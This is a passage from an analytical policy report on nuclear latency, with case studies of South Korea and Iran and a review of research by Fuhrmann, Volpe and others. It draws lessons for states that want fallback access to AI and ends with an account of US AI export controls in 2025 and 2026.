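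South Korea's arms procurement agency approved the acquisition strategy for the submarines on 6 November. Bahk (2026), in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*, reported that work should start in 2027 and the first boat enter service in the late 2030s. Seoul wants a separate military arrangement for the fuel under Section 91 of the US Atomic Energy Act, which would avoid reopening the 2015 agreement. The two governments had held only one vice-ministerial consultation. Song Ji-won wrote in South Korea's *Financial News* on 18 November that the fuel talks had made no progress. South Korea's ruling and opposition parties were preparing to lobby the Democrats in the US Congress, who could block an arrangement.

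The American government has its own reasons to keep South Korea cooperative. *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* (Park, 2026) reports that an American official described South Korean companies as near-essential partners in building reactors and said the United States had put about $3 billion into enrichment capacity to supply reactors at home and abroad. That investment weakens Seoul's commercial case for its own enrichment plant. In late November 2026, South Korea had an approved submarine project but no fuel for it, and the 2015 limits still applied.

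### Why 60 percent enrichment shortened Iran's breakout time

Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002. The IAEA later concluded that Iran had coordinated weapons-related work until the end of 2003 and continued some of it afterwards. Iran denied ever seeking a bomb and went on enriching uranium. Analysts such as Bowen and Moran came to see the country as a standard case of hedging.

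Analysts measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. If a plant turns an amount F of feed into an amount P of product and an amount W of waste, the work it has to do is

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. The table applies this formula to one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium, which is about 28 kilograms at 90 percent.

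| Feed | Uranium-235 left in the waste | Work needed (units) | Compared with natural uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 0.3% | about 5,400 | 100% |
| 5% | 1% | about 1,100 | 20% |
| 20% | 5% | about 260 | 5% |
| 60% | 20% | about 60 | 1% |

(An operator with richer feed can afford to leave more uranium-235 in the waste, which saves work but uses up more feed.)

Uranium at 60 percent has therefore already had about 99 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. A plant that needs a year to make one significant quantity from natural uranium could make the same amount from 60 percent material in about four days, plus the time operators need to rearrange the centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate the isotopes.

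### The 2015 deal and the American withdrawal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The two main limits were enrichment to 3.67 percent and a stock of 202.8 kilograms of enriched uranium (United Nations, 2025). Iran also shipped most of its existing stock to Russia and cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to 5,060, all of an old type. American officials estimated that these steps lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

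The separative work formula roughly reproduces that estimate. Each of these old centrifuges does a little under one unit of separative work a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,600 units. Starting from natural uranium, they would need about 14 months to produce one significant quantity, or about 12 months using the permitted stock as feed. American officials thought Iran would need additional time to turn the material into a weapon.

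Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran began to drop its commitments exactly a year later and had stopped implementing all of them by February 2021. Iran started enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021, and to 60 percent that April, days after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. In July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

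Iran became harder to inspect over the same period. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and in June 2022 it had the IAEA's surveillance equipment for the nuclear deal removed. The agency permanently lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, so they knew far more about Iran's uranium than about its ability to enrich more of it elsewhere.

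Supporters of the 2015 deal blame Trump's withdrawal for Iran's shorter breakout time, and the timing supports them, since Iran kept to the main limits for a year after he withdrew. Opponents answer that many of the limits were due to expire anyway and that the deal left Iran with its centrifuge expertise. Both points can be true. Iran returned to a short breakout time only about two years after its first breach, which shows that the deal had removed little of its underlying ability.

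### The last verified stock and the June 2025 strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later.

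The IAEA estimated in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the attacks began, nearly 50 times the ceiling in the 2015 deal. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that and estimated the rest from how the plants had been operating. If all of it was at 60 percent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between 10 and 11 significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, similarly said in PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* that Iran could build up to 10 bombs if it decided to. No other non-nuclear member of the NPT has produced and stockpiled uranium enriched to 60 percent.

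There was less evidence that Iran had decided to build a nuclear weapon. American intelligence agencies told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building one and that its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme halted in 2003. Israel's government maintained that Iran was secretly moving towards a weapon. Enriching uranium to 60 percent had no convincing civilian purpose, but it was also a way to put pressure on the United States to lift sanctions.

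The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that the IAEA knew to be operating, which together had held more than 20,000 centrifuges. They also damaged the area at Isfahan where Iran could make the uranium metal needed for a bomb. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent had probably survived. Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

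### What inspectors can still see

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Iran later let inspectors into some undamaged sites, but never into the bombed ones. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume. By then Britain, France and Germany had triggered the 2015 deal's "snapback" procedure, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, restored earlier UN sanctions resolutions. China, Russia and Iran reject this as legally void. Iran terminated the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information on its uranium.

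In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a much larger war whose opening strikes killed Khamenei. The IAEA stopped all inspections until June, when it visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

Bushehr is still the only Iranian nuclear site that inspectors can visit. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that they had inspected no other site in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting. Elsewhere in Iran, the agency relies on commercial satellite images and public information. It can't say how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is, how many centrifuges survive or whether enrichment has stopped.

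The Isfahan enrichment plant that Iran declared on the eve of the first war is a particular worry. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel complex. Iran could reach weapons grade quickly if it has a working plant near its 60 percent uranium, but it would have to build more centrifuges first if all of its existing ones are gone. Inspectors were inside Fordow, Iran's best-protected enrichment plant, three days before the 2025 strikes, but any breakout time published now rests on guesses about both the uranium and the centrifuges.

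Iran argues that military attacks and continuing threats have made normal safeguards "legally untenable". The IAEA replies that Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances. Iran's legal argument has a practical basis, since an accurate report on where the uranium is would also help anyone planning to bomb it. But refusing to report gives the United States and Israel more reason to assume the worst.

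### A deal that lasted three weeks

A ceasefire in April 2026 led to a memorandum between Iran and the United States on 17 June. American officials quoted in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) said the memorandum required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and waived sanctions without ending them permanently. It left the details to later talks. Fighting resumed on 8 July, and the two governments never reached the full agreement that was supposed to follow within 60 days.

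By October, Iran and the United States were arguing about enrichment again. Dominican Republic Post's *Iran's enriched uranium re-emerges as point of contention in US talks* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, reported that Iran claimed a right to enrich under the Non-Proliferation Treaty while Trump demanded that it stop entirely. Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said not even a particle of enriched uranium would leave the country. Vice President JD Vance called for "meaningful" cuts, but Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether he was softening the American demand or describing a preliminary step.

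According to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026), an Iranian official said on 5 November that Iran had sent a new nuclear proposal through Qatar but would discuss it only after the United States had met seven demands. Later that month, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled over the stock of enriched uranium. The two countries still had no settlement in early December.

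### Comparing the two cases

The biggest difference between South Korea and Iran is South Korea's alliance with the United States. South Korea relies on American troops and nuclear protection, so Washington can reward or punish it in many ways short of violence. The United States has had no diplomatic relations with Iran since 1980 and has cut off most trade with it. Washington could offer to lift sanctions, as it did in 2015, but it had few other peaceful means of pressure left once that deal failed.

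South Korea has also been more open to inspection than Iran, though not always. Park hid his programme, and the experiments disclosed in 2004 had gone unreported for years. Since then South Korea has kept its Additional Protocol in force. Iran restricted inspectors while enriching closer to weapons grade. Because this left other governments with less warning when they needed more, it alarmed them more than either change alone would have.

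The two countries also approached the threshold at very different speeds. South Korea has sought enrichment or reprocessing on and off for half a century and still has neither on an industrial scale. Iran went from the enrichment limits of the 2015 nuclear deal to 60 percent enrichment in about two years.

Suspected intent separates the two cases less clearly. South Korea had a weapons programme under Park, and one of its presidents talked openly about a bomb in 2023. Iran's leaders always denied wanting one, and before the 2025 strikes American intelligence had found no decision to build one. If stated intentions mattered most, South Korea should have caused more alarm. Other governments seem to have cared more about whom a bomb might threaten. Israel saw Iran as a mortal enemy, whereas the United States saw a South Korean bomb mainly as a danger to its alliances and to the treaty.

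Ward-Jackson and McBride propose AI latency for European countries, most of them American allies, so South Korea is a closer guide than Iran to how the United States might respond. South Korea's experience suggests that a supplier who dislikes an ally's hedge will delay, attach conditions and withhold parts. The country has spent more than a decade negotiating over the same few nuclear permissions, and it is also funding its own AI models.

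### Did Iran go too far or stop too soon?

One reading of Iran's case is that latency makes an attack more likely. Iran's short breakout time gave its enemies a reason to strike before it could finish a weapon, and its large, visible plants gave them targets. The June 2025 strikes fit this reading fairly well, since the enrichment plants were among the main targets. On this view, Iran would have been safer with a smaller stock of enriched uranium, a lower level of enrichment and inspectors in place.

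The 2026 war fits less well. By then the known enrichment plants were in ruins, so Iran was probably further from a bomb than it had been in June 2025, yet the United States and Israel attacked on a larger scale. The missing uranium was one reason for the war, but American officials also spoke of regime change. Japan has had far more weapons-usable material than Iran for decades and has not been attacked. At most, latency makes an attack more likely when a state already has powerful enemies and no protector.

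The opposite reading is that Iran was vulnerable because it stopped short of building a weapon. Getting close brought penalties such as sanctions, sabotage and the killing of its scientists, but Iran had no bomb to deter an attack. People who take this view often point to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and has not suffered a comparable attack.

North Korea is an imperfect comparison, however. Before it had nuclear weapons, it could already devastate Seoul with conventional artillery and had a defence treaty with China. A finished arsenal might have protected Iran, but the country would first have had to survive the final months of building a bomb, when its enemies would have had the most reason to strike. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, long before either country could have had a weapon.

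On both readings, a state without a protector is in danger while it is close to a bomb, but the expected responses differ. If governments conclude that latency invites attack, those without allies are likely to keep enrichment low, accept inspections or rely on imported fuel. If they conclude that Iran stopped too soon, some are likely to hide their work, shorten the time they spend near the threshold or leave the treaty before finishing a weapon. The number of openly latent states might fall in either case, so how governments treat inspectors would be a better sign of which lesson they had drawn than a count of enrichment plants.

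Little should change for American allies if latency invites attack, because attacking them would risk war with the United States. But if only a finished weapon protects a state, allies who doubt the American guarantee will want a bomb of their own, not just the option to build one. Lee's government has so far asked Washington for fuel and permission instead, which suggests that it still expects the guarantee to hold.

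Iran will probably provide the earliest evidence about unprotected states. In October 2026 it was still invoking its rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If it dilutes its 60 percent uranium under inspection in exchange for an end to the war, its leaders have presumably decided that being close to a bomb endangered them more than it protected them. If it instead withdraws from the treaty and keeps the uranium hidden, they have more likely decided that they should have built one.

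## What studies across countries find about latent nuclear states

Japan, South Korea and Iran differ in too many other ways for a comparison of the three to isolate the effect of latency. Political scientists have tried to isolate it by studying every country known to have had some latent capacity, but they disagree about whether latency protects a state or puts it at risk.

### How researchers measure latency

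In 2015 Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published the Nuclear Latency dataset, which lists all known enrichment and reprocessing facilities built worldwide from 1939 to 2012. Version 1.2 has 253 entries, according to its documentation, *nl_1.2_df*. The dataset includes small facilities, such as its first entry, a laboratory-scale site in Algeria with hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material).

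For his later book, *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann worked with nuclear engineers on a new version of the dataset that covers about 250 sites in 33 countries. In the book's theory chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, he separates two levels of latency. A country is partially latent if it has made only laboratory quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and fully latent if it has a pilot or commercial plant that could produce enough for at least one bomb.

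The dataset leaves out a lot that affects how quickly a country could build a weapon, including power reactors, warhead design and missiles. Belgium, for example, closed its reprocessing plant in 1974, so in the early 1980s it had no active programme of the kind the dataset records, while Argentina did. Yet Fuhrmann thinks Belgium could plausibly have built a bomb before Argentina if both had tried.

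He still prefers to count active plants, because they make other governments think about a bomb. He found no sign that anyone worried about a Belgian weapon in the early 1980s, whereas in 1958, when Belgium was planning to reprocess, the CIA expected "strong pressures" there to build one if France and West Germany did. Active plants also save a country time, since countries have needed about ten years on average to go from starting work on enrichment or reprocessing to producing significant quantities of bomb material. Of the 18 countries that tried to develop centrifuges for enrichment, only seven succeeded.

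Foreign help can shorten the time a country needs to build a bomb, and a count of its facilities will not capture that help. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* lists several cases, including Chinese assistance to Pakistan and the network through which the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. It argues that almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a bomb if it really wanted to. In *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, Smith and Spaniel (2018) estimated each country's nuclear proficiency statistically from a range of observed indicators. Their method lets researchers account for measurement error, which they cannot do with a plain list of plants.

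Some plants may also be missing, since governments have reasons to hide them. In a talk about the book, Fuhrmann said he could not be certain he had found every case. He was more confident about earlier decades because more intelligence files from them are now public. These include a 1970s CIA survey of the enrichment and reprocessing plants known at the time.

### How often latent states built weapons or came under attack

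Of the 33 countries in Fuhrmann's data, ten built nuclear weapons. According to Lodgaard's review of Fuhrmann's book, another ten reached full latency and 13 reached only partial latency. So 20 countries have been able to make a bomb's worth of material, and half of them built a bomb.

Some of the ten built their plants to make weapons and were latent only on the way there, as the United States was during the Second World War, so this does not mean that a fully latent state has a 50 percent chance of building a bomb. Fuhrmann found that governments that have firmly decided to build a bomb rarely give up. Iraq is one of the few that failed, and it took the 1991 Gulf War and intrusive inspections to stop it. Most of the countries that seem to have turned back had been hedging all along. Whether a state stops at latency therefore depends heavily on what it originally wanted.

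Fuhrmann argues that latency is, on balance, good for non-proliferation because it gives worried governments a halfway option. He thinks more of them would have built weapons if latency had no political value. This is plausible but hard to test because many latent states are American allies, and Fuhrmann considers those alliances a major reason why West Germany, Japan and South Korea never built a bomb.

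There is less evidence on attacks. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps identified 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered a preventive attack on another country's nuclear facilities. The count includes many attacks that were never carried out and covers nuclear facilities of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often latent states are attacked. For example, the Iraqi and Syrian reactors that Israel bombed would not have made either country latent under Fuhrmann's definition.

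Fuhrmann's theory chapter gives several reasons why a state should be safer once its enrichment or reprocessing plants are running. By then it usually has many scattered sites, and its scientists know how to rebuild them. Centrifuges are also easy to move. Before the Gulf War, an Iraqi scientist buried parts of an enrichment system in his garden. Bombing a working plant may also spread radioactive material, though the danger is much greater with reactors than with enrichment plants.

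Fuhrmann seems to have been right that a working enrichment programme is hard to destroy, but too optimistic that this would deter attackers. The June 2025 strikes hit Iran's working enrichment plants, but its most highly enriched uranium probably survived.

### Conflicting results on deterrence

Using their dataset, Fuhrmann and Tkach found that latent states were less likely to be the target of a military dispute. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark (2017) also identified latency by enrichment and reprocessing plants but looked at a wider range of military and bargaining outcomes. Their results suggested that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

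Mehta and Whitlark applied this to Iran, where they expected latency to do more harm than good to the economy and security after the 2015 nuclear deal. Renewed sanctions and two wars since then support their prediction, although Trump's withdrawal from the deal was also a major cause. Both studies also found some evidence that latent states are more likely to start conflicts. If so, it is hard to know whether latency or their own behaviour causes these states trouble.

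Fuhrmann now thinks the question in both studies, including his own with Tkach, was too simple. Both tested for an overall effect, whereas he expects latency to help some states and hurt others. He also doubts that either study shows cause and effect.

His theory starts from three ways in which a country without a bomb might deter an attack:

- It can threaten to build nuclear weapons in response, which he calls deterrence by proliferation.
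- It can threaten to build a weapon and then use it against the attacker, which is deterrence by delayed attack.
- It can leave others unsure whether it already has a weapon, which is deterrence by doubt.

A Yugoslav general openly warned in 1977 that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked. Allies can make a milder version of this threat to their protector. Fuhrmann (2025) reports in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* that Spain showed Secretary of State Henry Kissinger a study in 1973 indicating that the country could build a bomb quickly. Spain was not yet in NATO and wanted more American protection.

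Fuhrmann explains in words when deterrence by proliferation should work, but a simple inequality makes the logic easier to see. Suppose an attacker would gain G from an attack and would suffer harm H if its target later built a bomb. Leaving aside the other costs of war, the threat deters the attacker if

d · (p₁ − p₀) · H > G

Here p₁ is the chance that the target builds a bomb if it is attacked, and p₀ is the chance that it builds one if it is not. The factor d, which is between 0 and 1, reflects that people care less about later harm.

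Each of Fuhrmann's three conditions for success changes one or more of these terms. Being able to make bomb material raises p₁, because the attacker has less time to stop the target, and it raises d, because the bomb would come sooner. High stakes also raise p₁, since a country is more likely to accept the drawbacks of building a bomb when its vital interests are in danger. Restraint, meaning the country has not already decided to build weapons, keeps p₀ low. This matters because an attacker who expects the bomb whether or not it attacks has no reason to hold back. The threat also depends on H, and Fuhrmann points out that Japan would lose this kind of leverage over the United States if Washington stopped objecting to a Japanese bomb.

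Delayed attack and doubt don't depend on restraint in the same way, because the attacker fears a nuclear strike and not just a new nuclear power. But a country that seems to be racing for a bomb is more likely to provoke a preventive attack. No form of latency helps much against a very fast invasion. Fuhrmann said in his talk that a country facing an invasion like the one of Iraq in 2003 would probably have to be within days of a bomb for latency to help.

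### What Fuhrmann's statistics show

In *Reaping Rewards*, the main statistical chapter of his book, Fuhrmann (2024) tested how becoming latent affects fatal military disputes, international crises, foreign policy and American troop deployments. For foreign policy, he used United Nations votes from 1946 to 2010 to measure how closely pairs of rival countries agreed.

He used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in a pair's agreement after one of the two rivals becomes latent and subtracts the change over the same years in similar pairs where this didn't happen. For example, if agreement rose by ten points in the first group and four in the second, the estimated effect of latency would be six points.

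The results differed sharply between restrained programmes and those whose leaders had already committed themselves to building a bomb:

| Outcome | Restrained programme | Committed to a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a rival at the UN | 8–12% closer | 10–32% further apart |
| International crises | Fewer | Less reliable deterrence |
| Rival's own nuclear plans | Less likely to build weapons | Arms racing |

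Fuhrmann also found that American allies with restrained programmes eventually received more American troops, and that states committed to a bomb ran a significant risk of preventive attack. If latency has opposite effects on the two groups, the results of a study that combines them would depend on how many countries of each kind it includes, which could help explain the earlier disagreement.

The evidence for influence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Countries give up little by changing a UN vote, and a measure of agreement can't show which of the two rivals changed its position. A latent state might have gained influence over its rival, or it might have softened its own positions to calm the rival. Fuhrmann's own theory predicts that the benefits of latency may be small and that countries will obtain them inconsistently.

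Restraint is also hard to code. Fuhrmann's theory depends on what other governments believed a latent state was doing, but he classified programmes by what the state was actually doing. He acknowledged in his talk that officials in the same country often disagree about a rival's intentions, so he came to regard the statistics as secondary to the book's 20 case studies.

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

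Governments that feel threatened have more reason to build the enrichment or reprocessing plants that make a country latent, and they are also more likely to end up in a conflict whether or not they build them. Simply comparing latent states with all others will therefore make latency look more dangerous than it is.

Alliances distort the comparison in the other direction. When nobody attacks a latent American ally such as Japan, a study can credit latency with an effect of the American guarantee. These two errors may not cancel out, and their sizes will vary between samples. That may be another reason why Fuhrmann and Tkach disagreed with Mehta and Whitlark.

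Early attacks can also bias the data. If a state's only important facility is destroyed before it can make bomb material, the state may never be counted as latent, so the programmes that are counted will tend to be those that were harder or less tempting to attack.

Difference-in-differences deals with part of this by removing the effect of anything about a pair of rivals that stays the same, such as a shared border or a long-standing alliance. Matching similar pairs also helps. But neither method can remove the effect of an unmeasured threat that grows at about the time a country becomes latent. For example, Fuhrmann interprets the rise in American troops as an effort to reassure an ally because Washington worries that the ally is getting close to a bomb. A growing danger from a neighbour could also have led both the ally to build the plant and the United States to send the troops.

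Timing is another problem, because a plant usually takes years to build and other governments may react well before it opens. The years that the method treats as "before latency" would then already include some of the effect. Few countries have become latent, so one or two unusual cases can also change the result.

Researchers could learn more from a country that became latent for reasons unrelated to its security, but such countries are hard to find. Even when a country's motive is commercial, outsiders may doubt it. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) argue in *Atomic Ambiguity* that latency creates uncertainty about a country's intentions, and they study how this uncertainty affects American offers of cooperation.

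### Volpe's bargaining problem

In *Atomic Leverage* (2017), the political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that a state can have too much latency, as well as too little, to win concessions with it. Winning concessions differs from deterrence because the latent state wants another government to do something new, not just refrain from attacking.

He argues that a state seeking a concession from the United States has to persuade Washington that it will build a bomb without the concession and stop if it gets one. Washington won't grant a concession in return for a promise it expects the state to break. Getting closer to a bomb makes the threat more convincing but the promise less so. A very advanced state therefore has to sacrifice more to prove its restraint, such as by giving up equipment or accepting more inspections, and at some point the sacrifice outweighs the value of the concession.

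The following made-up numbers show how this could work:

| The state's capability | Chance of a bomb if the US refuses | Chance of a bomb if the US pays | Reduction the US is buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Able to make bomb material | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| Close to a finished weapon | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

A state has the most bargaining leverage at a middle level of nuclear latency, which Volpe calls the "sweet spot". In the cases his article covers (South Korea, Japan and North Korea), this level consistently matched the ability to produce fissile material. His later book, *Leveraging Latency* (2023), has case chapters on Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran.

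In the early 1990s North Korea threatened to produce plutonium for weapons unless the United States helped it with energy. The threat was believable because North Korea had a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. It could also offer to freeze both under inspection. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to do so in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making bomb material.

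The bargain broke down after American officials confronted North Korea in 2002 with evidence of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea sought concessions again in the Six-Party Talks, which also involved China, South Korea, Japan and Russia. Its promises were now much harder to believe, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

This fits Volpe's argument quite well, except that in the early 1990s the CIA put the chance that North Korea already had one or two bombs at about 50 percent, so North Korea may have been past the sweet spot when it got its best deal. The upper limit of the sweet spot is hard to identify in advance, and analysts risk deciding where it was only after seeing whether the bargain succeeded. Volpe's cases also include only states that tried to bargain, so they provide little evidence about how often latency brings concessions without any threat.

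Fuhrmann believes that being technologically closer to a bomb is better for deterrence, while Volpe finds that it eventually hurts bargaining. But both think a latent state has to reassure others, and they differ mainly over how hard this is once the state can make bomb material. Fuhrmann thinks the state can still reassure others by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and avoiding work on explosives, whereas Volpe expects this to keep getting harder.

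A middle power that keeps an AI reserve purely as a fallback does not need to make such a promise. It would face a version of Volpe's problem only if it tried to trade the reserve for better access to foreign models.

### Iran as a test of the theories

Iran offered an unusually direct test soon after Fuhrmann's book came out. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (Brewer, 2026) examined how Iran used its latency from the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 to January 2025. Brewer judged that Iran met all three of Fuhrmann's conditions: it could make bomb material, it faced very high stakes and, as far as American and Israeli intelligence could tell, it had not decided to build a weapon.

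Latency seems to have helped Iran at first. American officials worried that more pressure would lead Iran to expand its nuclear programme, and they persuaded their European allies not to censure it at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024. In the spring of 2024, Iranian officials began openly threatening to build a bomb. They made fewer threats that autumn, when an attack on the nuclear programme had become more likely. Brewer infers that they had come to think the threats invited an attack.

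Israel left the enrichment plants alone when it bombed Iran in October 2024. Brewer thinks American pressure explains this better than Iranian deterrence does, since Israel bombed the plants the following June, when a different American president did not hold it back. He concludes that Iran's latency brought it far more risk than benefit.

Fuhrmann's theory offers an explanation for why latency did not protect Iran. Two months before the June 2025 strikes, he wrote that Iran had the necessary technology but that some American and Israeli officials believed it was bent on building a bomb. He warned that this belief ruled out deterrence by proliferation and encouraged calls for an attack. The explanation is fair, but it relies on what Iran's enemies believed. By the standard he uses in his statistics, Iran's programme was restrained, and latency still failed to protect it.

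One failure does not refute a theory that expects latency to work only some of the time, but it does suggest that restraint offers little protection to a state whose powerful enemies don't believe the restraint is real. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work*, still names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as the countries best placed to benefit from latency. All three are American allies, so if nobody attacks them, it will again be hard to tell how much latency contributed to their safety.

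## How the United States has granted and withdrawn access to AI

Japan has never lost American nuclear protection, so its nuclear latency has not been tested as insurance against that loss. American allies have lost access to frontier AI models, but only for 19 days in June 2026. In 2025, the United States had tried to use a written rule to rank countries for access to AI, but it abandoned the attempt within four months.

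### The Framework for AI Diffusion

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced the Framework for AI Diffusion, which created a worldwide licence requirement for exports of advanced chips (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, 2025). The framework divided countries into three groups, and a buyer's group determined how easily it could avoid needing a licence.

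| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany | No national cap |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 chips per country up to the end of 2027, with exceptions |
| Countries under American arms embargoes | About two dozen, including China, Russia and Iran | Almost none |

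Commerce set the cap at 790 million units of processing performance per country. Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training AI models, counts for about 15,800 units, so the cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. Purchases of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer did not count towards the cap, and data-centre operators that Commerce had vetted could build on a larger scale. But a vetted cloud company from the top group could place no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country.

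The Framework also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Open-weight models were exempt. Fifty thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would need about two months to perform 10^26 operations. A middle-group country could therefore have trained a model of that size within its cap, but would have fallen behind as the leading companies built bigger clusters. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the control covered only the weights, so foreigners could have kept using American models over the internet.

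Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle group. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy chips without limits. Poland's government protested too.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The Commerce Department promised a replacement and said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, 2026). Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possible replacements, ranging from a stricter global licence without tiers to controls aimed at smuggling hotspots.

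Over the following months, Washington relied on older rules and separate deals. Controls from 2022 and 2023 still required licences for advanced chips going to China and several dozen other countries, including the Gulf states, while Japan and most of Europe could buy freely. The United Arab Emirates negotiated its own terms. In August 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a weakened chip, the H20, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December he said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 for 25 percent, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for it case by case. Poland and China both had better access to chips than under the Framework.

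### Nineteen days in June 2026

The United States had no comparable system for models. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists Japan, South Korea, France, Germany and India among those countries.

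A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive work, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards that block most requests for help with hacking.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable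 5* (2026) said its other models would stay available, so customers lost the newest Claude models but could still use slightly older ones.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while Fable stayed offline. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 partners, all American institutions. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

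OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, announced GPT-5.6 the same day, but limited it to a small group of partners. The government had approved each of the roughly 20 partners, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI had received no export order, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting the launch at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

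The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly for foreigners. Anthropic said on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a set of American organisations had regained access and that it was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including international ones. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

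| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected partners | General public | Unreleased |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Unreleased |
| 26 June | Over 100 American institutions | No customers | About 20 approved partners |
| 1 July | American institutions, with talks continuing on others | General public | Approved partners |

### The government's reasons

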